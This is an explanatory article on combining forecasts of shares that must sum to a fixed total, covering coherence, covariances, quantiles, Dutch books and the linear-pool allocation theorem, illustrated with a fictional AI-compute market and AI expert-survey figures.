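# Pooling forecasts of shares that must add up to a fixed total

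## Forecasting the parts of a fixed total

A *split* is a list of non-negative shares, one for each part of a whole, that add up to the whole. Examples are the percentages of a government's budget that go to defence, health and education, the market shares of competing firms, and the portions of a bank's assets held in cash, securities and loans, which are the subject of *Centered-Innovation MA for Bayesian Dirichlet ARMA* (2025). Statisticians call such a list a composition. The numbers may be shares from the start, as probabilities are. Bacon-Shone and Grunsky point out in *Compositional data* that they may also begin as amounts, such as weights, areas or expenditures, which are then divided by their total.

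Dividing each part by the total makes every share depend on all the parts. *Compositional data analysis* (Greenacre, 2021) converts what European countries spent on four budget items in 2019 into percentages. Belgium's are 3.7% for defence, 31.5% for the economy, 35.8% for health and 29.0% for education. Adding a fifth item, such as social protection, would lower all four percentages even though Belgium's spending on those items had not changed. A share therefore has meaning only relative to a stated whole, and forecasters who assume different wholes are answering different questions. Ratios between parts stay the same when items are added, so Belgium spent about 1.23 times as much on health as on education however many other items the table includes.

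Forecasts for the parts of a fixed total must add up to that total, so raising the forecast for one part means lowering the forecast for at least one other. People often forecast the parts one at a time, and if they don't make this adjustment, no possible outcome can match the full set of forecasts.

### Four forecasters and one market

Suppose four forecasters predict the percentage split of next year's newly installed AI compute (the hardware that trains and runs AI models) among company A, company B, company C and everyone else. The companies, forecasters and numbers are fictional.

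| | A | B | C | Everyone else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 50 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 100 |
| Forecaster 2 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Forecaster 3 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| Forecaster 4 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 120 |

Each row is a *point forecast*, which gives one number for each part and doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A *predictive distribution* assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes. From it one can calculate, for example, the chance that A's share is more than 60%.

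A forecast is *coherent* when it obeys the constraint exactly, which for a split means that the shares add up to the total and none is negative. The *excess* is the sum of the forecast shares minus the true total. It is zero for the first three forecasters and 20 points for Forecaster 4, who answered a separate question about each of the four parts and never saw the answers side by side. None of those answers looks unreasonable alone. For company A, 45% lies between the answers of Forecasters 1 and 2. The error is visible only in the sum, and the row needs a repair to become a split.

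*Pooling* means combining several forecasters' numbers into one forecast. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, describes the two most popular methods. The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic average of the forecasts. The *geometric pool* is their weighted geometric average, rescaled to add up to the total. The linear pool of coherent splits is also coherent, provided that each forecaster has the same weight for every part. Medians and other quantiles of coherent splits may not be. If one of the forecasts is incoherent, the linear pool includes part of its excess. With equal weights, the linear pool of all four rows is 36.25, 31.25, 18.75 and 18.75, which adds up to 105 and so includes a quarter of Forecaster 4's excess.

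Pooled shares may not add up to the fixed total if the weights differ from one share to another. *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series* (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2024) describes the usual practice as combining forecasts one variable at a time, with weights estimated from that variable's forecasts alone. An analyst might then decide that Forecaster 1 knows company A best, Forecaster 2 knows B and C, and Forecaster 3 understands the small buyers. Using each forecaster's numbers for those shares gives 50, 40, 20 and 40. Each forecaster's own set of shares adds up to the fixed total, but the combined set adds up to 150.

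Forecasts can be incoherent even when no one has been careless. Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* that the data satisfy the constraint, but forecasts made by different agents typically do not. The same happens when one analyst fits a separate statistical model to each part. Standard methods that ignore the constraint can produce shares above 100% or below zero, as *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (2026) describes for market shares.

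An excess also guarantees a minimum amount of error, which can be calculated before the outcome is known. If $f_i$ is the forecast share of part $i$ and $x_i$ is its actual share, the errors $f_i - x_i$ always add up to the excess, because the actual shares always add up to 100. Forecaster 4's errors will add up to plus 20 points, so the absolute errors across the four parts will total at least 20 points. A coherent forecaster's errors add up to zero, so if Forecaster 1 turns out to be 10 points too high on A, the other three numbers must together be 10 points too low.

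### Why some parts must move in opposite directions

The fixed total links the uncertainty about the parts as well as the numbers themselves. The future shares can be treated as random quantities $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with total $T = X_1 + \dots + X_n$. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. A quantity's covariance with itself is its variance, and a correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

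If $T$ never varies, nothing can covary with it, and so $\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, T) = 0$ for every part. Writing $T$ out as a sum gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = 0.$$

Because the total is fixed, each part's variance and its covariances with the other parts sum to zero. If a part's share is uncertain, its variance is positive, so its covariances must sum to a negative number and at least one of them must be negative. If there are only two parts, their correlation is exactly −1, and if there are four statistically interchangeable parts, each pair has a correlation of −1/3.

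Two shares can rise and fall together and still satisfy the identity. For example, two futures might be equally likely, with a split of 60, 20, 10, 10 in one and 40, 30, 20, 10 in the other. Their average is Forecaster 1's row. B and C move together, perhaps because they buy from the same supplier, and their covariance is +25. The variance of A is 100 and its covariances with B and C are −50 each, so the sum for A is 100 − 50 − 50 = 0. For B the sum is 25 − 50 + 25 = 0.

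A forecaster who treats the parts as separate problems loses all of this. In the example, A's share has a standard deviation of 10 points and B's has one of 5. If the two were independent, their combined share would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The true figure is 5, because the combined share is either 80 or 70. Assuming that all four parts are independent gives the total a standard deviation of about 12 points, although the total cannot vary.

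Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that dividing two unrelated quantities by the same third quantity makes the results correlated, and the geologist Felix Chayes showed in 1960 that a constant sum forces some correlations below zero. According to Aitchison's *Compositional Data Analysis*, most researchers ignored these warnings and went on correlating percentages. A negative correlation between two companies' shares is weak evidence of rivalry, because the constant sum alone can produce one.

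The remedy is less settled. Pawlowsky-Glahn and Egozcue, in *About covariance and correlation in the simplex*, accept that the constant sum biases correlations towards the negative, but they attribute this to measuring shares with ordinary sums and distances, and propose a geometry based on the logarithms of ratios between parts. Bacon-Shone and Grunsky think this works well for many data sets but badly for some, especially those in which a part has a share of exactly zero, since zero has no logarithm.

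### Chances and shares

Forecaster 1's list of 50, 25, 15 and 10 could answer either of two quite different questions.

One question is which of the four will install the most new compute. Exactly one answer will turn out to be true, so the numbers are probabilities of exclusive outcomes. In Pettigrew's example of this kind, two epidemiologists, Amira and Benito, consider whether the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019. Amira gives a probability of 0.5 that it will and 0.1 that it won't. Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6. Their numbers sum to 0.6 and 0.8, so both forecasts are incoherent, with a negative excess. If each pair had summed to 1, it would have been a complete forecast, because the two outcomes cover every possibility.

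The other question is what share each of the four companies will install. Here the outcome is itself a split, perhaps 47, 28, 12 and 13, and the forecaster's list gives only the centre of what they expect. A full forecast is a probability distribution over splits. The usual starting point is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which has two parameters: a mean split and a concentration, a single number that sets how tightly outcomes cluster around the mean. For a part with mean share $\mu_i$ and a concentration of $\phi$, the variance is $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)/(\phi+1)$. If Forecaster 1's row is the mean split, company A's share has a standard deviation of about 16 points with a concentration of 9, and 5 points with a concentration of 99. The point forecast is the same in both cases, but someone signing a supply contract would treat the two full forecasts very differently.

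*Forecasting the Evolving Composition of Inbound Tourism Demand* (2026) applies this approach to tourism and uses the concentration to measure uncertainty about future market shares. In *A Bayesian Dirichlet Auto-Regressive Conditional Heteroskedasticity Model for Forecasting Currency Shares* (2025), the concentration also changes over time, so the model's forecasts can be less uncertain in calm periods than in turbulent ones.

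The answers to both questions must add up to 100%, and the same pooling formulas work on either. The answers also converge as the concentration of a Dirichlet distribution falls towards zero, because nearly all the probability moves to splits in which one part takes everything. But they are not interchangeable. A forecaster who is sure that the shares will be 50, 25, 15 and 10 should give A a probability of 100%, not 50%, of installing the most. Another forecaster may give A an even chance of coming first while expecting it to take only 35% of the market. If an organiser words the question loosely and half the forecasters answer each version, the average will be meaningless but will still add up to 100%, so checking the sum won't reveal the problem.

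### When the total is uncertain too

The shares of a market add up to 100% by definition. Next year's spending on AI compute, in dollars, also equals the sum of what each company spends, but nobody knows yet what that sum will be. *Coherence is not enough* (Hu and Kang, 2026) distinguishes a structural identity, which holds because of what the quantities are, from a total that somebody supplies from outside. Forecaster 4's total of 120% breaks an identity and cannot be right. If four analysts predict company budgets that add up to $120 billion and a fifth predicts a total of $100 billion, the four disagree with the fifth and may be right.

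Hu and Kang illustrate an outside total with two shops whose expected demands are 40 and 60 units, while management has announced a total of 85. They work through six defensible ways of adjusting the two forecasts to match that total. Under all six, the forecasts add up to 85, but the first shop's figure ranges from 27.51 to 51.11. Adding up is therefore a weak test of a method, even when the total is credible, so choosing between methods requires another criterion.

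When the total is uncertain, the right-hand side of the covariance identity is $\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, T)$ instead of zero, and it can be large and positive. In a boom year every company may spend more than forecasters expected, so the dollar amounts can all be positively correlated, even though some of the shares must still be negatively correlated.

Shares alone do not determine amounts. Aitchison gives the example of a planter outside his house that contains water, soil and seed. Water makes up three sixths of the contents in the evening and six ninths in the morning. Rain may have doubled the water overnight, or wind may have blown away half of the soil and seed, and the proportions would be the same either way. Likewise, a company whose share of new compute rises from 50% to 67% may have doubled its purchases while other companies' purchases stayed the same, or bought the same amount while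 the others halved theirs.

A common way around the problem is to forecast the total and the shares separately, then multiply them. This works if the shares and the total are unrelated. Hu and Kang show the error that arises when they are related, using the number of unemployed people, which equals the unemployment rate times the labour force. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, one with 10 unemployed out of 100 and the other with 40 out of 200. The average rate is 15% and the average labour force is 150, which gives a product of 22.5, but the average number of unemployed is 25. The difference of 2.5 is the covariance between the rate and the labour force. For the same reason, if company A tends to take a larger share in years when the industry spends more, its average share times the average total will understate its expected spending.

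## Which summaries of a forecast have to add up

The fixed total applies first to outcomes, so a predictive distribution should give no probability to splits that don't add up to 100%. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026) requires every simulated future to satisfy this constraint. But forecasters usually publish only one or two numbers for each part, such as a mean or a 90th percentile, and someone uses them to make a decision. These numbers may not add up to 100% even when every possible outcome does, and that is not always a mistake.

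### Means and medians

Suppose the rows of Forecasters 1, 2 and 3 are three equally likely scenarios for next year's split.

| | A | B | C | Everyone else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 50 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 100 |
| Scenario 2 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Scenario 3 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| Mean | 33.3 | 30 | 16.7 | 20 | 100 |
| Median | 30 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 80 |
| 10th percentile | 20 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 70 |
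| 90th percentile | 50 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 150 |

The means add up because the order of averaging and adding makes no difference:

$$E(X_1) + \dots + E(X_n) = E(X_1 + \dots + X_n) = 100.$$

The means of the parts add up to the total however the parts depend on one another. This requires only that the constraint be linear, as a sum is. Means may not satisfy a constraint that involves a product, such as the number of unemployed people being equal to the unemployment rate times the labour force.

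A median is the middle value for one part, and the medians of different parts can come from different scenarios. Here A's median comes from Scenario 2, where B has 40%, but B's median is 25%. Half of the missing 20 points come from "everyone else", which has 10% in two scenarios and 40% in the third. If the 40 were 90, the median would still be 10, but the mean would rise. Forecasts of small shares are often skewed this way, because a small share can't fall below zero but can rise a long way.

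Medians add up when every part has a symmetric distribution, because they then equal the means, which always add up. They also add up when there are only two parts, because one share is always 100 minus the other.

Kolassa (2023), in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, gives an example without a fixed total. Two products have the same skewed demand distribution, with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The mean of their total is 4 whatever the correlation between them, and their medians add up to 3.356. The median of the total is 3.420 with a strong positive correlation, 3.672 with none and 3.828 with a strong negative one. The sum of the medians is therefore furthest from the median of the total when the correlation is negative, and a fixed total forces some correlations to be negative.

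AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) has the same gap. It asked machine learning researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity.

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 10 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 60 |
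| Mean answer | 24 | 26 | 18 | 17 | 14 | 99 |

Each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%, so the means do too, apart from rounding. The medians add up to only 60%. Rescaling them to total 100% would put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at about 8%, well below the mean of 14%.

The median also does not show changes among the most worried respondents. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, the proportion who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, while the median answer was 5% in both years. That 9% of respondents accounts for at least 4.5 points of the 14% mean in 2022. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that in the 2023 survey the mean fell to 9% and the median stayed at 5%. The 5% correctly describes the median respondent, but it is not one share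 of a split that adds up to 100%.

### Quantiles away from the middle

Upper quantiles add up to more than the fixed total, and lower quantiles add up to less. Suppose company A's share has a 10th percentile of 40 and a 90th percentile of 60. Its only rival gets the rest, so the rival's 90th percentile is 100 minus 40, or 60. The two 90th percentiles add up to 120. The excess of 20 is the gap between A's 10th and 90th percentiles, so it grows with the forecaster's uncertainty.

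However many parts there are, their quantiles can add up to 100 at every level only if the forecaster is certain. As the level rises from 10% to 90%, no part's quantile can fall, so if the sum stays at 100, none can rise either. Each part's 10th percentile would then equal its 90th.

When the total isn't fixed, quantiles can add up under a weaker condition. Hu and Kang show that, for continuous distributions, the true quantiles of the parts add up to those of the total at every level exactly when the parts all reach their 10th percentiles together, their 90th percentiles together, and so on. Shares of a fixed total can't do this, because one share can rise only if another falls.

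Hu and Kang's main theorem on quantiles is about repairing a distribution whose draws don't add up. The repair uses a linear formula, in which each repaired number is a weighted sum of the original numbers plus a constant. An analyst could repair the draws and then read off each part's 90th percentile, or read off the percentiles first and repair those. Hu and Kang prove that for any level other than the median, the two methods can give the same results for all distributions only if each repaired number depends on at most one original number, with a positive weight.

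A linear repair of a split meets that condition only if it ignores the forecasts and returns the same split every time. The repaired shares must add up to 100 whatever the original forecasts were, so if raising one forecast raises one repaired share, it must lower another, which requires a negative weight.

For normal distributions and a simple sum, Hu and Kang also give the size of the discrepancy. Adding the parts' quantiles overshoots the quantile of the total by

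$$z_\alpha \left(\sum_i \sigma_i - \sigma_T\right),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of part $i$, $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the total and $z_\alpha$ is the normal quantile for the chosen level (about 1.645 for the 95th percentile). The bracket measures how much the parts' errors cancel out. When the total is fixed, $\sigma_T$ is zero and nothing reduces the overshoot. Take Forecaster 1's row as the mean of a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 99. The four standard deviations are about 5, 4.3, 3.6 and 3 points, so the four 95th percentiles add up to about 126 even though this is quite a confident forecast.

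Hu and Kang measured the effect in data on overnight trips within Australia, which cover 76 regions, eight states and the whole country. They fitted a standard time-series model to each of the 85 series and made 28 forecasts, each one quarter ahead, for 2011 to 2017. For each forecast they calculated the national 95th percentile twice, once by adding up the regions' 95th percentiles and once by adding up the regions' distributions and taking the 95th percentile of the result.

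The sum of the regional percentiles was always higher than the national percentile, by about 3.2 million trips. The median discrepancy was 159.9% of the width of the 90% prediction interval for the nation and 64.3% for the states. A more elaborate repair that accounts for the sizes and correlations of past errors reduced the national figure only to 115.3%. The discrepancy is this large because the sum of 76 upper percentiles is the total for a quarter in which every region has exceptionally many trips at once. The study covers one data set and assumes normally distributed errors, so the percentages are not a guide to other cases, but the direction of the error follows from the formula.

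### Whether to force quantiles to add up

It is better to report means or the whole joint distribution than to force quantiles to add up. Forecasters can publish the joint distribution as a file of simulated splits, each adding up to 100. Readers can then calculate whatever they need, including figures for combinations of parts. In the three scenarios above, the combined share of A and B is 75, 70 or 45, so its median is 70, but adding the separate medians gives 55. Kolassa likewise argues that researchers should put less effort into making point forecasts coherent and more into forecasting joint distributions.

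Han and colleagues (2021) take the opposite approach in *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series*. They train a model to forecast several quantiles at once, with a penalty that pushes the median forecasts towards adding up. The medians then guide the other quantiles. They concede that quantiles are not additive, and warn that a separate penalty for every quantile could make the results worse. Hu and Kang object that unless the parts always rise and fall together, a set of quantiles that adds up at every level must misstate at least one quantile. The outcome may then no longer have a 90% chance of falling below a stated "90th percentile".

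The oil industry adds quantiles as a matter of policy. Companies may define proved reserves as the amount they have at least a 90% chance of recovering, which is the 10th percentile of the possible amounts. The industry standard, as quoted in training slides from the Society of Petroleum Evaluation Engineers (SPEE, 2021), recommends simply adding these estimates above the level of a field, property or project. McLane, in *Quantifying Uncertainty Related to Aggregation*, calls this addition "mathematically illegitimate" and points out that it makes company totals increasingly conservative.

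In a made-up example, a company has ten independent projects. The amount recovered from each is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, so each project's proved reserves are about 74.4 units. The ten figures add up to 744, but the company has a 90% chance of recovering at least 919 units and a more than 99.99% chance of recovering at least 744.

The convention is practical because nobody has to estimate how the projects' results are correlated, so two auditors will reach the same figure. That may be a good enough reason to publish the sum, provided that nobody reads it as the company's own 10th percentile. However, adding quantiles does not always err on the side of caution. Hu and Kang consider two independent events, each with a 4% chance of causing a $1 million loss. The 95th percentile of each loss is zero, and so is the sum. But the chance that at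 least one event happens is 7.8%, so the 95th percentile of the total loss is $1 million.

### When readers want a typical value

A reasonable objection to the rule is that readers want to know the typical share for each part, and the mean may not be typical. In the three scenarios, the mean share for "everyone else" is 20%, but the share is either 10% or 40% in each one. A planner who deals only with small buyers might find the median of 10% more useful, with a warning that the share could be 40%.

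The simplest answer is to publish the medians in their own column, labelled as medians and without a total. If the typical values must add up, someone has to decide what the adjustment should minimise. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (West, 2020) treats this as a decision problem. Medians give the smallest expected absolute error when there is no required total. West shows that when there is one, and errors on all parts count equally, the best forecast by that measure uses the same percentile for every part, but not necessarily the 50th.

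For instance, suppose two parts have means of 40 and 60 and follow exponential distributions, which have many small values and a few large ones. Their medians are about 28 and 42. If the forecasts must add up to 100, West's formula gives the means, 40 and 60, as the best "typical" forecast. Each mean is the 63rd percentile of its part's distribution.

In the three scenarios, the medians have an expected absolute error of 26.7 points, summed over the four parts. Raising any one median by a point takes it further from the outcome in two scenarios and closer in one, which adds a third of a point to the expected error. Adding the 20 points needed to reach 100 therefore raises the expected error to 33.3, however the points are divided, as long as no part goes above its highest value in the scenarios. The row of means, the medians rescaled to 100 and the whole of Scenario 1 all have this expected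 error, but Scenario 1 has the advantage of being a split that could happen.

### Totals that limit a decision

Coherence can also be a requirement on a decision. Hu and Kang's two shops expect to sell 40 and 60 units. There are six answers for them because the total of 85 can mean different things. Demand is more uncertain at Shop 1, with a standard deviation of 20 units against 10 at Shop 2. Running short costs 9 per unit at Shop 1 and 1.5 at Shop 2, and an unsold unit costs 1 at either. The last column gives the expected cost of using each pair of numbers as the stock levels.

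| Meaning of the 85 | Procedure | Shop 1 | Shop 2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed total | Average demand in futures where the total is 85 | 27.51 | 57.49 | 146.98 |
| Expected total | Smallest change to the distribution that makes the mean total 85 | 28.70 | 56.30 | 140.62 |
| Accounting identity | Lower both forecasts by the same amount | 32.50 | 52.50 | 123.15 |
| Accounting identity | Lower each forecast in proportion to its variance | 28.00 | 57.00 | 144.31 |
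| Resource limit | Stock levels with the lowest expected cost | 51.11 | 33.89 | 91.11 |
| Declared policy | Split the 85 equally | 42.50 | 42.50 | 96.87 |

An accounting identity, such as market shares adding up to 100%, must hold in every draw from the forecast. An observed total, by contrast, is evidence about what happened. If a trade body reports that the industry installed less compute than expected, forecasters should lower their estimates most for the companies they were least sure about. For the same reason, adjusting to the observed total lowers the estimate for Shop 1 by 12.5 units and the estimate for Shop 2 by only 2.5.

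A resource limit restricts what someone can do but doesn't change the forecast. A cloud company with 85,000 chips can't allocate more than that, but its customers may still want 100,000. The best stock level for Shop 1 is above its expected demand because shortages there are so expensive. Setting stock levels to the averages for an observed total would cost 61% more.

A declared policy, such as a rule that reserves half of a national computing facility for universities, fixes the allocation directly. It may also change how people behave, so Hu and Kang note that judging its real cost would require a causal model as well as the original forecast.

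West gives a related warning about "what if" totals. Updating a forecast on a total treats that total as an observed event with a probability under the forecaster's own distribution. When a manager asks what the shares would be if spending fell by half, the lower total is an assumption, and West argues that treating it as an observation is generally unjustified.

The right number to report also depends on how someone will use it. In the tourism study, Hu and Kang compared two sets of regional forecasts from the same distribution, the means and the 80th percentiles. The means had the lower squared error in 19 of the 28 quarters, in line with the general result that the mean minimizes expected squared error. When underestimates were penalized four times as heavily as overestimates, the 80th percentiles did better in all 28 quarters.

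### Prices that add up to 120

An older argument for coherence, which applies to exclusive outcomes, is based on betting. The statistician Bruno de Finetti equated a person's degrees of belief with the prices at which they would bet, and called the beliefs coherent if no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

Suppose Forecaster 4 is asked which of the four buyers will install the most compute, and gives them probabilities of 45%, 35%, 25% and 15%. A bookmaker sells a ticket on each buyer that pays $100 if that buyer comes first. By Forecaster 4's own numbers, the fair prices are $45, $35, $25 and $15, or $120 for all four. Exactly one ticket pays out, so Forecaster 4 loses $20 by buying the full set, whoever wins. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the probabilities add up to less than 100%, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead. Someone who used the medians from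 the 2022 survey as prices would sell a full set of five tickets for $60 and then have to pay out $100.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that any betting prices that violate the laws of probability allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, showing that prices that obey those laws can't lead to a guaranteed loss, at least when the number of bets is finite. Probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% obey the laws, but they may still be very inaccurate.

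The betting argument applies to means, not medians, because the fair price of an uncertain payment is its mean. A probability is the mean of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the argument covers probabilities as well as shares. If four contracts each pay $1 per percentage point of a different buyer's share, the full set always pays $100. Under the three scenarios, the fair prices are the means, $33.3, $30, $16.7 and $20, which add up to $100. The medians add up to 80, but a forecaster who reports a median of 10 for "everyone else" is not offering to sell that contract for $10, because its mean payment is $20. No one can exploit medians that fail to add up unless the forecaster uses them as prices.

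There are several objections to the argument as a test of rationality. The forecaster can refuse to bet, and may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to take advantage. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that incoherent prices also allow a guaranteed gain, which he calls a "Czech book". Forecaster 4, for example, could sell all four tickets for $120 and pay out only $100. A person can also reasonably give 50% to a mathematical statement that they don't know is a logical truth.

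The encyclopedia's conclusion is more modest than the original argument. If a person's beliefs determine how they value bets, incoherence is a defect in their valuations, though this doesn't make every incoherent person irrational. The objection about unknown logical truths matters little for splits, because finding the inconsistency only requires adding a few numbers. Researchers have also used the guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent language models' forecasts are.

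## Pooling splits that each add up

Forecasters 1, 2 and 3 each gave a coherent split, so their forecasts need no repair before pooling. But there are several sensible ways to pool them, and they give different answers. The table gives each forecaster the same weight.

| | A | B | C | Everyone else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 50 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 100 |
| Forecaster 2 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
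| Forecaster 3 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| Linear pool | 33.3 | 30 | 16.7 | 20 | 100 |
| Geometric averages | 31.1 | 29.2 | 16.5 | 15.9 | 92.7 |
| Geometric pool | 33.5 | 31.5 | 17.8 | 17.1 | 100 |
| Medians | 30 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 80 |
| Medians, rescaled | 37.5 | 31.25 | 18.75 | 12.5 | 100 |

If $x_{ij}$ is forecaster $i$'s share for part $j$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the linear and geometric pools are

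$$p_j = \sum_i w_i x_{ij} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_j = 100 \cdot \frac{\prod_i x_{ij}^{w_i}}{\sum_k \prod_i x_{ik}^{w_i}}.$$

The geometric averages add up to only 92.7 because a geometric average is below the arithmetic one unless all the numbers are equal, and the gap grows as the forecasters disagree more. Rescaling then raises all four averages by the same 7.9%. The parts on which the forecasters roughly agree therefore get larger shares than in the linear pool, and the most disputed parts get smaller ones. Company C rises from 16.7 to 17.8, while "everyone else", with forecasts of 10, 10 and 40, falls from 20 to 17.1.

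Rescaling the medians can change a share that every forecaster agrees on. If Forecaster 2 had answered 35, 40, 15 and 10, all three forecasters would have given C 15%. The medians would be 35, 25, 15 and 10, which add up to 85, and rescaling would raise C to 17.6%. In *Settling the Score*, Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2023) prove that this can happen only with at least four parts and at least three forecasters.

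### The allocation theorem

There is a theorem in favour of the linear pool. Wagner (2009), in *Allocation Aggregation for a Finite Valuation Domain*, uses the name "allocation problem" for any set of numbers that must add up to a fixed positive total. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner published the basic result in 1981, and János Aczél, C. T. Ng and Wagner returned to it in 1984. It assumes that there are at least three parts and that the pooled forecast is always a coherent split, whatever coherent splits the forecasters report. It also needs two conditions:

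- Independence: the pooled share for a part depends only on the forecasts for that part.
- Agreed zeros: if every forecaster gives a part zero, its pooled share is zero.

The only rule that meets all of these conditions is a weighted arithmetic average, with the same weights for every part.

The proof is short. Let $x$ stand for the list of forecasts for company A, one from each forecaster, and $y$ for the list for company B. Suppose that everyone gives the remainder to C and nothing to the other buyers. If $f_A$, $f_B$ and $f_C$ are the pooling rules for the three companies, then

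$$f_A(x) + f_B(y) + f_C(100 - x - y) = 100.$$

Now suppose that every forecaster transfers B's share to A. B has an agreed zero, the forecasts for C are the same as before, and

$$f_A(x + y) + f_C(100 - x - y) = 100.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $f_A(x + y) = f_A(x) + f_B(y)$. When $x$ is zero for every forecaster, this becomes $f_A(y) = f_B(y)$, so A and B have the same rule $f$, and $f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)$. The same steps work for any pair of parts. The only nonnegative functions with this property are weighted sums, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, with nonnegative weights. If every forecaster gives a part 100, its pooled share must be 100, so the weights add up to 1.

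With only two parts, the first equation reduces to $f_A(x) + f_B(100 - x) = 100$, which many rules satisfy, including the median.

The same reasoning explains why weights can't differ from part to part. Let $w_{ij}$ be forecaster $i$'s weight for part $j$. If the forecaster moves one point from part $j$ to part $k$, their split still adds up to 100, but the pooled total changes by $w_{ik} - w_{ij}$. The pooled total can stay at 100 for all possible forecasts only if the two weights are equal.

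This is inconvenient when forecasters know about different things. Suppose three forecasters have equal weights for A, B and C, but Forecaster 3 understands small buyers and so has half the weight for "everyone else", with a quarter for each of the other two. Rescaling the pooled shares to total 100% would cut A from 33.3% to 31.7% because of Forecaster 3's knowledge of small buyers.

A better method is to split the question in two. The organiser first pools the share of "everyone else" using the special weights, which gives 25%. The organiser then takes each forecaster's split among A, B and C alone and averages these with equal weights, which gives 40.7%, 38.0% and 21.3%. Applying those figures to the remaining 75% gives 30.6%, 28.5% and 16.0%. The result adds up to 100%, but it depends on how the organiser chooses to group the shares.

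### Doubts about the conditions

Independence is the most questionable condition. Wagner and Shattuck (2012), in *An impossibility theorem for allocation aggregation*, call it "radically anti-holistic", because it rules out using a forecaster's other answers to judge the one in question. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, give a comic example. Mr. X wants to know whether former US president Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and asks two professors he doesn't know. To catch eccentrics, he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. One professor gives New Jersey 85% and is sure that Nixon is human. The other gives New Jersey 90% and is sure that he is not. Mr. X would reasonably give the second professor no weight at all, but if he saw only the answers about residence, he would probably weight the two equally. (Kyburg and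 Pittarelli concede that a person who believes in aliens might keep careful track of where they live.)

Splits offer the same kind of evidence. If Forecaster 3 reached 40% for "everyone else" by counting obsolete chips, the 20% for company A is probably wrong for the same reason.

Still, without independence, a part's pooled share can change even when nobody has changed their forecast for that part. If Forecaster 3 changes the split to 20, 35, 15 and 30, the rescaled median for company A falls from 37.5 to 33.3, although every forecast for A is the same as before. Elkind and colleagues, who study the division of budgets, point out that people with a stake in a part may well complain about this. They also studied rules that pool each part separately and then rescale, as the geometric pool and the rescaled medians do. They found that with four or more parts, the equally weighted linear pool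 is the only such rule that is continuous, treats all participants alike and keeps any share on which everyone agrees. The linear pool already satisfies independence, so dropping independence adds no other rule of this kind with those properties.

The geometric pool can change a share that the forecasters agree on. Forecasters 1 and 2 both give "everyone else" 10%, but their geometric pool gives it 10.2%. The error is small enough that someone who likes the geometric pool for other reasons could accept it.

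The condition on agreed zeros excludes rules that mix in a fixed split, such as 90% of the average forecast plus 10% of an equal split. Under that rule, each part's share depends only on the forecasts for that part, and the total is still 100%, but with four parts, one to which everyone gave zero would receive 2.5%. That may be an improvement if forecasters tend to be overconfident or write zero when they mean "under half a percent", but it makes no sense for a company that has closed.

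The theorem also assumes that a share can be any number from 0 to 100, although people usually report whole percentages. Wagner shows that if forecasts and pooled shares must both come from a finite set of values, the two conditions leave only dictatorial rules, which copy one forecaster. Bradley (2012), in *Realistic opinion aggregation*, reaches the same conclusion. With whole percentages, for example, the theorem's conditions imply that one extra point from forecaster $i$ always raises the pooled share by the same amount, $w_i$. These weights must be whole numbers that add up to 1, so one forecaster has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0.

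This matters less in practice than it sounds, because the organiser can publish decimals. Rounding the linear pool to 33, 30, 17 and 20 is also harmless, but it breaks independence, because the rounded shares add up to 100 only if the rounding of one part takes account of the others.

### Merging parts

The linear and geometric pools also differ when the organiser changes the list of parts. Suppose company C is too small to list, so the organiser adds its forecasts to those for "everyone else", giving 25, 30 and 55 for the combined category. The linear pool of that category is 36.7, the sum of the earlier pooled shares of 16.7 and 20, and A and B don't change. The geometric pool is 36.4, whereas the separate pooled shares added up to 34.9, so A falls from 33.5 to 32.8 and B from 31.5 to 30.8.

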